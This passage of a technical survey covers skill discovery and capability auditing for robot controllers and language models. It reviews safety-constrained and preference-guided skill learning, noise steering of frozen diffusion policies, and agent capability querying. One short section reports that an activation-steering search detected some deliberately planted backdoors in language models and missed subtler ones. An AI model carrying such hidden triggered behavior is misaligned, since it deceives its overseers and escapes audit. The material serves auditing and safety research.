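Most researchers who train robots with skill discovery want safe, useful skills, not every behavior the body allows. Unguided training often fails to produce such skills. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* trained DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid whose actions consist of 69 numbers. With METRA, its arms, legs and head moved independently and at random. In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), Kim, Kwon and colleagues had a simulated two-armed robot use unguided skills to move a box on a table, and almost every episode broke at least one of their safety rules.

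*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* argues that mutual information mainly determines which value of z goes with which behavior. It does not distinguish meaningful behaviors from arbitrary ones, so the behaviors must come from another source. In DIAYN that source is random exploration, which can be enough for a simple robot but rarely produces coherent movement in a humanoid.

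Many recent methods add guidance from people, rules or examples. The x-y prior was an early form of this guidance because it specified which differences between skills DADS should count.

### Choosing what a skill may change

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, use environments whose state is a list of separate variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up a certain tool. They give each skill one or more target variables and the reward

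r = Σ rᵢ − ℓ.

Here rᵢ is an ordinary VIC, DIAYN or LSD reward calculated from target variable i alone. The penalty ℓ depends on how much the other variables have changed since the skill began.

When DIAYN learns 16 skills, a skill that should only change the agent's position can receive a reward of at most 2.77 nats per step. Colaço Carr and colleagues set DIAYN's penalty at up to 10 for each variable, so a skill that tramples a plant on the way loses far more reward than it can gain.

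The researchers tested the method in three small grid worlds. In one, which had four rooms and four tools, two skills targeted each tool and the remaining eight targeted the agent's position. The researchers calculated what fraction of all states the agent could reach by running one skill after another, and combined the results for different numbers of skills into a single score. Focusing the skills raised this score from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC, from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN and from 0.61 to 1.84 for LSD. Part of the gain came from the researchers' knowledge that the tools mattered, which they had built into the focused methods.

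An earlier method, DUSDi, also assigns skills to variables, but it discourages side effects by minimizing the mutual information between a skill and the variables it isn't meant to control. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that if every skill for moving a robot's gripper also knocks over a cup of coffee, the cup gives no information about which skill is running, so DUSDi imposes no penalty. Their own method applies a penalty whenever the cup falls.

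This difference mattered in a grid where the agent was supposed to collect resources without walking over three plants. The training reward left out the plants. Agents with focused skills still avoided them, but agents with DUSDi or ordinary skills walked over plants while earning the reward.

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* applies a similar idea to the four-legged robot ANYmal. The user divides the robot's state into parts, gives each part its own z and chooses a method for it. METRA worked well for position, which has no fixed limits, and DIAYN for turning. Using both gave nearly as much variety in position as METRA alone and nearly as much in turning as DIAYN alone. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* also adds a reward for a stable posture, which cut the share of steps with forbidden thigh contacts from 4.04 to 0.03 percent. On the real robot, a person could combine skills, such as walking while tilting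 its body. But when the researchers added a box to the state, the robot often learned to push it by ramming it, since choosing the variables determines what a skill affects but doesn't control how gently it does so.

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills and divided the robot's state among three discriminators to prevent static skills. One discriminator received the robot's velocities, another the direction of gravity relative to its body, and the third information about its joints. The reward was the average of their scores, so a pose that only the joint discriminator can recognize receives at most a third of ln 100, or 1.54 nats, while a skill that all three recognize can receive up to 4.61 nats.

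With a single discriminator that received all the inputs, most skills were motionless poses, and the skills covered 22.2 percent of the state space. The best single discriminator, which received no joint data, reached 49.6 percent, and the three discriminators together reached 58.7 percent, a relative gain of 18.3 percent. The coverage score included only velocities and the direction of gravity, and it treated each variable separately, so it didn't count new leg movements or new combinations of speed and tilt.

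### Learning what people prefer

Sometimes people recognize a bad behavior when they see it but can't write a rule against it in advance. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, developed a method, HaSD, that learns from comparisons. A person watches two short recordings of the agent and chooses the better one. A network then learns a score r_H for each state and action, so that the totals R₁ and R₂ for two recordings predict the person's choice:

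P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

If the first recording has a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, the predicted probability is 0.73. HaSD adds this score to LSD's reward:

r = α r_H + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The number α balances diversity against alignment with the person's preferences. If a step earns 0.3 for moving in the skill's direction and has a preference score of −0.5, its reward is 0.3 when α is 0 and −0.2 when α is 1. Nobody knows the best α beforehand, and retraining for each candidate value would require a lot of human feedback. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore built a second version that gives α to the policy as an extra input and varies it during training, so a user can adjust α afterwards without collecting more comparisons.

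They tested this in a round room with four hazardous areas. With α at 0, the skills spread over the whole room, including the hazards, much as LSD's did. As α rose, the skills avoided the hazards but reached fewer places.

In a further test, a controller that received no information about the hazards used the skills to reach random goals. The table includes a method that first learns to satisfy the preferences and then diversifies its behavior.

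| Method | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD incurred almost 50% fewer safety penalties than LSD while reaching nearly as many goals. Some danger remained, so the skills on its list are not necessarily all safe.

Most of the preferences in these experiments came from a formula that imitated a person. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's. The researchers also provided 1,400 comparisons themselves, which took an hour, and got results similar to those with simulated preferences. Real users who don't know the task might be less consistent.

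A comparison shows which recording a person prefers, but not what kind of behavior it contains. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, uses human labels such as "running" or "irrelevant" instead. The method divides the skill space equally among the relevant types of behavior, so easy behaviors can't take space from the others. In a navigation test with 2 to 16 types, the preference method became much worse at covering them all once there were four or more, while the labeling method still covered them fairly evenly.

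Labels are especially useful for an inventory because they also name its entries. In a test with real feedback, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, using an interface that let them add new types as they watched. A person could therefore name an unexpected behavior if it appeared in the recordings and they thought it relevant.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, needed even less feedback. They used labels of "good", "neutral" or "bad" for about 40 clips of 20 steps each. Their method compares a new state with the labeled ones in METRA's latent space, where states that are a few steps apart lie close together. It calculates the distance d from the new state to the nearest state with each label, and combines the three distances into a weight:

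w(s) = [exp(−d_neutral) + 2 exp(−d_good)] ÷ [exp(−d_bad) + exp(−d_neutral) + exp(−d_good)].

COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by a weight for each state, so traveling through bad areas earns less. A state at distance 1 from a bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 4 from a good one, for instance, has a weight of 0.33.

In one test, the ant was supposed to go north. Luan and colleagues counted the permitted squares it visited and subtracted the forbidden ones. METRA scored −1,426 on average, COLLIE 1,333 and a version with hand-designed weights 1,381. With only ten labels, COLLIE's average dropped to 801, and its scores varied widely between runs. A program supplied the labels using the known boundaries, although COLLIE also did well when the researchers randomized some labels near the boundaries.

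### Limiting the chance of failure

When people can state a safety rule, the agent doesn't have to infer it from their choices. Kim and colleagues maximize the mutual information between a skill and the changes it causes, but require the probability of an unsafe state to stay below a limit ε. Their simulated robot had two arms with 14 joints in total, and they called a state unsafe in any of five cases:

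- A joint went beyond 95 percent of its physical range.
- A joint turned faster than 10 radians per second.
- The robot experienced a contact force of 100 newtons or more.
- A hand moved faster than 2 meters per second.
- The box left the area the robot could reach.

Checking only the current state would be too late, because a fast-moving arm may already be unable to stop. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of future failure, with later failures discounted. The policy maximizes

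Q_skill − λ(Q_safe − ε),

where Q_skill is the expected skill reward and Q_safe is the estimated risk. The weight λ rises when the risk exceeds the limit and falls when the risk is below it.

Each training episode ran three randomly chosen skills in a row, 100 steps each, so the robot also had to stay safe when switching between them. In longer episodes, the safety rate gradually fell but stayed above 90 percent. The researchers then trained controllers to use the skills to move the box, rotate it or do both. With unrestricted skills, almost no episodes were safe, although a single violation made an episode count as unsafe. Controllers with the safe skills broke far fewer rules and learned faster. Kim and colleagues suggest that they learned faster because the restrictions left them fewer actions to search through.

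### Examples and games

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* guides the 69-action humanoid with 20 recorded human motions of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching. Before training, a network assigns each recording its own direction in the skill space. During training, the humanoid learns with DIAYN's reward, sometimes using a recording's direction and sometimes a random one. Given one recording of a sidestep to the right, it learned to sidestep in several directions. After training, users can choose how closely a skill should resemble its recording.

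The researchers chose DIAYN because METRA's rewards sum to zero when the agent returns to the state where it started. A walking cycle ends in the pose where it began, so its total reward under METRA would be zero unless the state included something like the humanoid's position.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery* needs only the rules of a game. Two copies of a robot compete at sumo, fencing, air hockey or boxing. Every ten steps, a high-level policy picks one of five or six skills, and a low-level policy carries it out. Both policies learn from the game's reward, and the low-level policy also gets a mutual information reward for making the skills recognizable.

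To measure how varied the skills were, the researchers had a vision-language model describe a video of each one and compared the meanings of the descriptions. For the ant and a humanoid, the game skills scored about twice as high as those from the best earlier method, and for a robot arm they scored 28 percent higher. The researchers note that a robot learns only what its game requires, so one trained on boxing probably won't learn to handle small objects.

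As with DADS, combining skills can produce behavior that no single entry describes. In air hockey, each of the arm's five skills moved it to one part of the table and held it there. The arm hit the puck by switching between these skills. Someone who read only the five descriptions would expect the arm to stay nearly still. In boxing, one of the strongest punches came from switching between two particular skills.

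### What the guided lists leave out

Guidance makes an inventory easier to read, but it can also remove the entries an auditor most needs. In the grid with plants, Colaço Carr and colleagues assigned four skills to resources and twelve to position. None targeted the plants, so "destroys a plant" is missing from the list, although the agent could do it in one step. Kim and colleagues note that their rule about keeping the box within reach may not suit tasks such as throwing. A robot trained under that rule would probably not learn to throw, and an auditor couldn't tell from its skills whether it was unable to throw or the rule had discouraged throwing.

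This matters less if the guided network will control the robot, since the absence of throws from the list then reflects what that network has learned. But its safety rate was below 100 percent, and the failures happened while it was running skills from the supposedly safe list. Someone reading the description "pushes the box left" wouldn't know that the push is occasionally violent. If engineers later retrain the network without the rule, the list will no longer be a reliable guide to what the robot can do.

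Methods that look for meaningful behavior can also miss behavior that matters for safety. *Leveraging Human Feedback* acknowledges that its method learns only skills that people find meaningful, and considers this desirable for aligned behavior. In the game study, the instructions for describing the ant told the model to answer "no semantic meaning" if it couldn't identify a useful task for the behavior, and such answers added nothing to the diversity score. A robot that repeatedly throws itself against a wall could therefore count as having no skill, even though a safety inspector would want to know about the behavior.

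### Sorting the list instead of filtering it

An auditor could instead train skills without guidance, keep them all and use a safety or preference score to decide which to watch first. None of these researchers tested this, so the case for it is inferred from how their scores work.

The preference score in HaSD is a function of states and actions, so it can rate a recording of any skill. With α set to 0, the adjustable version could also supply the unfiltered list. Luan and colleagues' weights could also do the sorting. Luan and colleagues prove that, given enough labels, a classifier using these weights has an error rate at most about twice the lowest possible rate. For example, if the best possible classifier were wrong 10 percent of the time, theirs would be wrong at most 18.5 percent of the time. The proof doesn't show how accurate the classifier is with 40 labels.

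An auditor should probably rank each skill by its worst step, because a robot that moves gently for 199 steps and hits someone on the last one may still have an excellent average score.

Kim and colleagues' safety critic would be harder to reuse, because it estimates risk on the assumption that the policy it was trained with stays in control. If that policy always brakes before touching the box, the critic may rate a fast approach as safe, even for a skill that never brakes. The auditor would have to train a new critic on the unfiltered skills. For rules as explicit as these five, running each skill in simulation and counting the violations would be simpler.

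Sorting by a learned score also works best for dangers that people have already seen. A new harmful behavior may resemble none of the labeled examples and end up in the middle of the list, so the auditor would need to check a random sample of the skills as well as the lowest-scoring ones. Luan and colleagues' way of choosing clips to label could help, since it favors states that are far from the ones people have labeled.

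An auditor could also reverse the guidance in a simulator to search for harmful skills. Hussonnois and colleagues warn that α must not be negative, because the agent would then discover skills contrary to human values, but those could be the skills an auditor wants to find. Training one policy to cause as much harm as possible finds one way for things to go wrong, while combining a negative α with the diversity reward might find many. This too is untested, and if the negative weight were too strong, every skill might lead to the same hazard, just as a strong positive weight reduced the variety of safe skills.

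## Finding behaviors inside a policy that is already trained

DIAYN, METRA and their guided successors all train a new policy, so an engineer examining a controller already in use can't attribute the skills these methods find to that controller.

Some researchers have applied skill discovery to networks that are already trained. They either search for inputs that make a fixed network behave in different ways, or train the network further so that a label selects its behavior. Further training makes it harder to tell which behaviors the network originally had.

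### Diffusion policies and their noise

Engineers often train robots to imitate demonstrations. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average action will drive straight into the obstacle. A diffusion policy is designed to avoid this by turning random noise into actions. During training, the program blends a demonstrated action a with a vector of random numbers w, and the network learns to undo the blending. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) use as their example in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, the blend is

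(1 − t)a + tw,

where t runs from 0 for the clean action to 1 for pure noise. The trained policy starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps until a short sequence of actions remains. If these steps involve no further randomness, the actions depend only on the state and the starting noise. Some noise vectors may then send the robot left and others right.

A policy normally draws fresh noise every time it chooses actions. To improve performance, Patil and colleagues instead used the same noise vector throughout, and in 46 of 51 tasks they found a vector that beat ordinary random noise. Fixing the noise also shows what else a policy can do. In one task, a robot had to reach a finish line past three levels of obstacles, and the demonstrations covered two kinds of route. Across 300 random vectors, the robot took a wide range of routes, including a rare one that was absent from the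 demonstrations.

This search requires no training, but it may miss behaviors that need different noise at different moments, because the vector stays fixed throughout an episode.

### Behavioral Mode Discovery

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) train a second network to choose the noise. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, they fine-tune diffusion policies with a task reward. Such fine-tuning tends to leave a policy with only its highest-scoring behavior, so their method, BMD, first finds the other behaviors in order to preserve them.

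To find behaviors, BMD keeps the diffusion policy π(a|s,w) frozen and trains only two small networks, a steering policy π(w|s,z) and a discriminator q(z|s) like DIAYN's. Training uses DIAYN's loop and reward, but in each state the steering policy picks a noise vector w, which the frozen policy turns into actions.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already trained steering policies for ordinary tasks, treating the frozen policy as part of the environment. It also noted that different noise vectors can produce the same action. BMD doesn't count such noise vectors as different behaviors, because it compares only the resulting states. The noise affects the next state only through the action, so it can't carry more information about that state than about the action: I(W;S′) ≤ I(W;A).

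Longhini and colleagues start with short episodes and gradually lengthen them, because a skill is easier to keep recognizable over a few steps. They also add random noise to the discriminator's inputs during training so that it doesn't rely on tiny differences between states.

### Recovering known behaviors

Longhini and colleagues used policies with known behaviors to check whether the mutual information reflects what a policy has learned. They trained three diffusion policies to move a point from the center of a plane to one, two or four goals, then ran BMD on each with four skill labels. The table also includes the effective number of skills.

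| Goals in the demonstrations | Mutual information (nats) | Effective number of skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 2.9 |

The result for one goal matters most for an inventory. If the steering policy could easily invent behaviors, it would have sent the point in several directions even though the diffusion policy had learned only one. The score of zero is evidence that the steering policy couldn't easily invent behaviors, at least in this simple environment.

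The other two counts are too low, probably because every episode starts at the center, where the skill can't be inferred from the state. When Longhini and colleagues plotted the paths for the policy with four goals, each label produced a distinct path.

Their robot experiments are a less direct test because they added a task reward after the discovery stage. In some versions they also changed the diffusion policy's weights or corrected its actions. Only the runs that did neither are informative about the original policy.

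In one such experiment, the four-legged robot ANYmal had learned from demonstrations to walk to four different goals. With BMD, two of three training runs kept all four. In the third, two labels led to the same goal and one goal was missing. Steering with the task reward left the robot with a single goal, with or without a bonus for random or novel behavior. The labels were arbitrary, so the same label usually selected different goals in different runs. An auditor comparing lists from two runs would first have to match the behaviors.

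BMD kept fewer behaviors in a task with 24 routes around obstacles. The original policy succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on 20 of the routes. After training with BMD and the task reward, the steered policy reached that rate on 10, compared with 2 without BMD. These figures don't separate the routes BMD failed to find from those that disappeared once the task reward favored shorter ones.

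In a simulated kitchen, the original policy completed at most two of four tasks in an episode, such as opening the microwave and then moving the kettle. When steered with BMD and the task reward, it completed three tasks in three different sequences, although one sequence was missing in some runs. The original policy's weights hadn't changed, but the steering policy had learned which noise would link the original policy's movements together. The longer sequences are therefore abilities in the narrowest of the three senses only if "the right input" includes carefully chosen noise.

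### What a search over noise would miss

BMD varies the policy's noise input while keeping the situation fixed. Suppose a warehouse controller stops for people, reverses away from fallen shelves and ignores its noise input. It has at least two behaviors, but BMD would score it zero in any one situation. Someone has to think of putting a fallen shelf in the simulation to discover how the controller reacts to one.

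Diffusion policies can also ignore their noise by accident. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies to rotate a T-shaped block by 180 degrees. Clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations were equally common in every training batch, but each policy settled on one direction and turned the block that way in 97.6 percent of trials on average. Eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 trials. Given 256 different noise vectors, the policies produced actions that matched only 2.6 different demonstrations on average, compared with 174 for a reference model built directly from the demonstrations. A search over noise might find only one direction in such a policy, and that result would probably be accurate, because the policy had failed to learn the other.

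The number of labels limits how many behaviors BMD can find, as it does for DIAYN. When the researchers moved the goals in the four-goal task and allowed corrections to the policy's actions, BMD recovered only three goals with four labels. With eight labels, the variant that added small corrections to the actions recovered all four. Longhini and colleagues explain that the discriminator sometimes classifies nearby states as different behaviors, so two labels can end up on the same goal. An auditor would therefore need more labels than there are behaviors, without knowing how many behaviors there are, and would have to remove the duplicates afterward.

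An inventory may also become outdated when the robot wears out. After Longhini and colleagues disabled one of ANYmal's leg joints in simulation, its success rates on the four goals were 2, 92, 79 and 98 percent.

### Subgoals inside a frozen network

Many controllers have no noise input, but researchers can still change their internal activations. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to predict the actions of agents that visited colored locations in various orders, either in a grid world or by controlling the simulated ant. The training data didn't include which location an agent was heading for.

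The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to adjust its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. At each step, the adjustment was

e ← e + Ue,

where e is the list of activations at the middle of the network and U is a matrix chosen by the metacontroller. The metacontroller learned to make the frozen network's predictions more accurate, with a penalty on how much information it used to choose U.

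The researchers knew the agents' true subgoals, so they could compare the metacontroller's output with them. The metacontroller kept using one adjustment until the agent reached a location, then switched to a different adjustment. These switches coincided almost perfectly with changes in the true subgoal. Individual adjustments corresponded to behaviors such as "go to blue".

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained the two networks together instead of freezing the first. In most of these runs, the metacontroller switched only once, at the start, and its adjustments no longer corresponded to subgoals. This suggests the frozen network had already learned to represent the subgoals. But the metacontroller also learned from demonstrations, including more skillful ones than the frozen network was trained on, so it may have contributed some of the ability to reach the subgoals.

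In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), Andrew Mack described an earlier search of this kind that needed no demonstrations. He added a vector of fixed length to the activations in an early layer of a language model, and adjusted the vector's direction to change the activations in a later layer as much as possible. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic problem, made a small model work step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11 to 63 percent.

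Mack also tested whether the method could find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors trained into a model on purpose. It found some backdoors using a prompt that didn't trigger them, but failed on subtler ones. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the model's wording, if anything, so the learned vectors did more than disturb the model at random.

### UpSkill: one label for each way of answering

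In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer the same question in different ways. They put a label such as "Strategy 3" in front of a math problem and trained the model so that the label influenced its answer. Varied attempts are more useful than near copies when a computer can check the answers.

The model earns a reward for each token, a word or piece of a word, that is more likely under the current label than under the average label:

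r = Σₜ log [ p(yₜ|x,z,y₍<ₜ₎) ÷ (1/N) Σ p(yₜ|x,z′,y₍<ₜ₎) ].

Here x is the problem, z is the label, yₜ is the current token and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far. The inner sum runs over all N labels. If a token has a probability of 0.5 under the current label and 0.1 under each of four others, its average probability is 0.18 and the reward is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.18), or 1.02 nats.

Like the DADS reward, this one treats all labels as equally likely at every token, even when the earlier text has revealed the label. A long answer can keep earning rewards after that point, so the total can exceed the mutual information. With five labels, the mutual information can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, but Shah and colleagues report average scores as high as 8.05. Using the exponential of that score to count strategies would give more than 3,000 instead of five.

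The researchers combined this reward with one for correct answers and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on three models. They trained on 2,000 grade-school math problems and tested on 500 others, with one attempt for each of the five labels. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts and the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt. The results for trained models come from the run that did best on the second measure.

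| Model | Reward used in training | Correct attempts | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | None | 53.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Correctness | 58.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Correctness and labels | 64.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | None | 77.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Correctness | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Correctness and labels | 78.0 | 94.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | None | 31.2 | 70.4 |
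| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Correctness | 36.2 | 75.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Correctness and labels | 20.4 | 60.6 |

The label reward clearly helped Qwen, while Llama gained little and the smallest model got worse. The table omits runs that had obviously failed, so it makes the method look more reliable than it is.

Answers could also differ without using different mathematics. In one Llama run, label 1 led to chaotic, self-referential answers, label 3 to answers that began by retelling the problem, and label 4 to very long explanations. Labels 2 and 5 both gave tidy step-by-step solutions, so one was a duplicate. A Qwen model answered in Spanish under one label and in Chinese under another. Like an ant's static poses, such differences in style and language are easy to tell apart but of little use as a list of abilities. Shah and colleagues tried rewarding differences in meaning instead,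 but training became unstable. Using 10 or 20 labels didn't improve the chance of getting at least one correct answer.

The labels were more meaningful in a small arithmetic task, where a network had to combine two digits to make a third. The network came to favor different operations under different labels, and under one label it used only division and remainders. With the label reward, at least one of five attempts succeeded 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent without it. But the success rate of single attempts fell from 79.3 to 39.0 percent, because under some labels the network mostly used operations that rarely work.

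### Did the search find the behavior or create it?

Some of UpSkill's failed runs show how training can create the behaviors it appears to discover. In these runs, the model learned to write a different kind of gibberish for each label, which earned a high label reward. An inventory of the trained model would have to include these kinds of gibberish, but they are weak evidence of what the original model could do.

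Freezing the weights keeps a search from changing the model, but a behavior it finds may still come from the search rather than the model. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) searched for vectors that make a frozen GPT-2 model write a chosen sentence, and found ones that did so almost perfectly. Such a vector has up to 768 numbers, which is enough to store much of the sentence itself, so extracting a sentence this way doesn't show that the model already had it.

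BMD's steering policy could also add information. It has three hidden layers of 256 units, with more than 130,000 weights between them, and it chooses new noise as the situation changes. If some noise vector could produce any action, the steering policy could in theory learn every skill from scratch and use the frozen policy only to turn noise into actions. By contrast, picking one of Patil and colleagues' 300 random vectors adds at most log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, so a complicated route found that way must owe most of its structure to the policy and the environment.

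One control would be to repeat the search on an untrained network with the same architecture. If steering produced the same behaviors there, they could not be attributed to the original training. Longhini and colleagues didn't do this, though their policy with one goal served a similar purpose. The comparison should include the behaviors themselves as well as mutual information, because an untrained network might score high by moving erratically in many distinguishable ways.

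Another control is to plant known behaviors and check whether the search finds them, as Longhini and colleagues did with goals and Mack did with backdoors. If the search misses one, a researcher should confirm that the network learned it before blaming the search, since the policies in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often hadn't. It would also make sense to plant rare behaviors, which no experiment described here tested. The four goals were about equally common in the demonstrations, but the behavior an auditor most needs to find might appear in only one of a thousand.

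It also helps to measure how likely a behavior is without steering. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions and its policy turns left at each with a probability of one half. With ordinary noise, it turns left every time in about one episode in a million, but a steering policy could make it do so in every episode. Such a rare behavior may not matter in everyday use, but it would if someone could tamper with the noise. Keeping the steered noise close to ordinary noise reduces the difference between how often the behavior occurs with and without steering. Longhini and colleagues penalize unusual noise. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) adds a learned correction to random noise instead of replacing it, which preserved more of the frozen policy's variety.

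UpSkill's theory suggests a precise version of this check for language models. It relates mutual information to the chance of at least one correct answer by assuming that the labeled strategies, averaged together, behave exactly like the original model. With five labels, no strategy can then be more than five times as likely as the original model to give a particular answer. If strategy 3 gives an answer half the time, the original model must have given it at least 10 percent of the time. Under this assumption, training could only divide the original model's answers among the strategies, without adding new ones.

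The main experiments didn't enforce the condition, but another set came closer by penalizing the average strategy for differing from the original model, with no reward for correct answers. Qwen's share of correct attempts barely changed, from 53.4 to 55.0 percent, while its chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts rose from 86.0 to 90.0 percent. One would expect this if the labels mostly sorted answers the model could already give. Shah and colleagues didn't use the condition to test where behaviors come from, but an auditor could by calculating the original model's probability for each answer on the list.

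Another option is to find behaviors by training, then try to reproduce them without the trained weights. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports training 20 adapters to make a Qwen model behave in new ways. For five of them, a single vector calculated from the average change in activations matched the adapter's behavior and could steer the model. Those five are better candidates for behaviors the original model already had. The other 15 could be products of the training, or behaviors that one vector is too simple to reproduce.

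## Capability lists made by querying an agent

Steering methods look for behaviors by changing a network's inputs or activations. Researchers can also study an agent from the outside by giving it tasks and recording what happens. A group at Arizona State University does this for planning agents and describes the results in a vocabulary the user supplies. Lu and colleagues have one language model invent tests for another. Both approaches produce written lists of the tested agent's capabilities, without using mutual information.

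### Actions and capabilities

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) distinguishes an agent's actions from its capabilities. Its main example is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, where the hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and escape through a door. The actions are keystrokes, which are the same for every agent, so listing them gives no information about a particular agent. A capability such as "defeat Ganon" depends on how the agent plans, and a software update can add or remove it without changing the keystrokes.

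The method needs a simulator, an agent that tries to reach any state it is given, and a vocabulary of predicates. A predicate is a statement that is true or false in each state. The Zelda vocabulary has seven predicates, including "this object is at this location", "the monster is alive" and "Link is next to this object".

The program finds candidate capabilities in four steps:

1. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal, and records every state along the way.
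2. It translates the recorded states into the vocabulary and drops repeats, since many states that differ in their pixels look the same in words.
3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability. The predicates that became true or false are its effects.
4. It replaces particular objects with variables and merges candidates of the same form, so that walking up to the key from different cells becomes one capability.

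The program then works out the preconditions, the facts that must hold for the capability to work. The finished description of "defeat Ganon" looks like this:

| Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|
| The player is in cell 1 | No change |
| The monster is in cell 2 | The monster is not in cell 2, and cell 2 is empty |
| The monster is alive | The monster is not alive |
| The player is next to the monster | The player is not next to the monster |

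The program can find a way to defeat monsters without being told to look for one. It only needs a term for "alive" and a way to detect when that term no longer applies to a monster.

### Testing what matters

A recording shows what was true when the agent defeated Ganon, but not which of those facts were necessary. If Link was carrying the key in every recorded win, the key might be a precondition or a coincidence.

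Each predicate can be true, false or absent in a capability's preconditions, and likewise in its effects. Verma and colleagues rule out descriptions where a predicate is true in both places or false in both, which leaves seven combinations per predicate. Even if each of the seven Zelda predicates could appear only once in each place, a single capability would have 7⁷ = 823,543 possible descriptions. The program avoids testing them all by settling one predicate in one place at a time, which takes 14 decisions in this simplified case.

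For each question, a planner looks for a situation where two candidate descriptions predict different results. Suppose one description requires the monster Ganon to be alive and the other requires him to be dead. The program puts Link beside a living Ganon and asks the agent to reach a state without Ganon. Only the first description predicts that the agent can do this, so when the agent succeeds, the program discards the second.

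### When the list is complete

Verma and colleagues prove that as the number of random recordings grows without limit, the method finds every capability the vocabulary can express, with probability one. The proof relies on these conditions:

- The environment is deterministic and fully visible, and its rules don't change.
- The vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities without ambiguity.
- The random recordings have some chance of including each capability.
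- The agent can get from any state to any other state that looks the same in the vocabulary.

The last condition holds in the Zelda game even though the vocabulary leaves out which way Link is facing, because Link can turn around. It would fail for a robot if the vocabulary left out battery charge. A robot with a flat battery would then have the same description as a charged one, and the list could include jobs it can't start.

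This theorem offers a complete list for one particular agent, but the list covers only what the chosen words can describe, whereas PWSEP, the algorithm that finds every vertex, covers everything a body could do. The experiments also did not meet the theorem's conditions, because the recordings came from tasks aimed at properties the user had named in advance.

Verma and colleagues tested the method on four small video games, using agents that followed a hand-coded policy and agents that used a standard search algorithm to find a route to each goal. The hand-coded agents almost always needed more queries, because the requested states were often off their usual route. The search agents explored the whole state space for each query, so their lists come close to describing what the game permits, while a list for a hand-coded agent is better evidence of what one controller does.

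### Can people read the descriptions?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people for a user study and analyzed the answers of 84. One group read descriptions of six learned capabilities, and another read descriptions of the keystrokes. Both groups then answered five questions about how Link could get from one pictured state to another. The capability group was significantly faster on every question and gave more correct answers, probably in part because a plan made of capabilities has far fewer steps than the same plan in keystrokes.

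In a more direct test of readability, the 43 people in the capability group matched each description to one of eight short summaries. Everyone recognized "go next to Ganon", "go next to key", "defeat Ganon" and "open door". Ninety-one percent recognized "go next to door", and 84 percent recognized "pick key", with the rest choosing "break key". Readers therefore agreed closely on what the agent could do, even though they had not watched a recording of it.

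### Outcomes that depend on chance

Real robots sometimes drop things. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, extended the descriptions to include probabilities. Their example is a café robot with a command for picking up an item. The robot's arm must be empty, its battery must have charge, and the robot and the item must be in the same place. The command then has three possible outcomes:

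| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot is holding the item |
| 0.2 | The battery has no charge left |
| 0.1 | Nothing changes |

An entry that read only "picks up items" would hide the one-in-five chance that the robot stops in the middle of the café.

This version takes the names of the robot's commands as input, so it explains known commands rather than discovering new capabilities. It writes short policies that lead to different results under different descriptions, and has the agent run each one five times. It first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting. Verma and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, if the vocabulary is complete and an observer can tell the outcomes apart in at least one state. They tested the method on five simulated agents. On the four where they could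 compare it with GLIB, an earlier method that explores by setting itself goals, it matched GLIB's best accuracy with at most 4 percent as much data.

### Agents that run on language models

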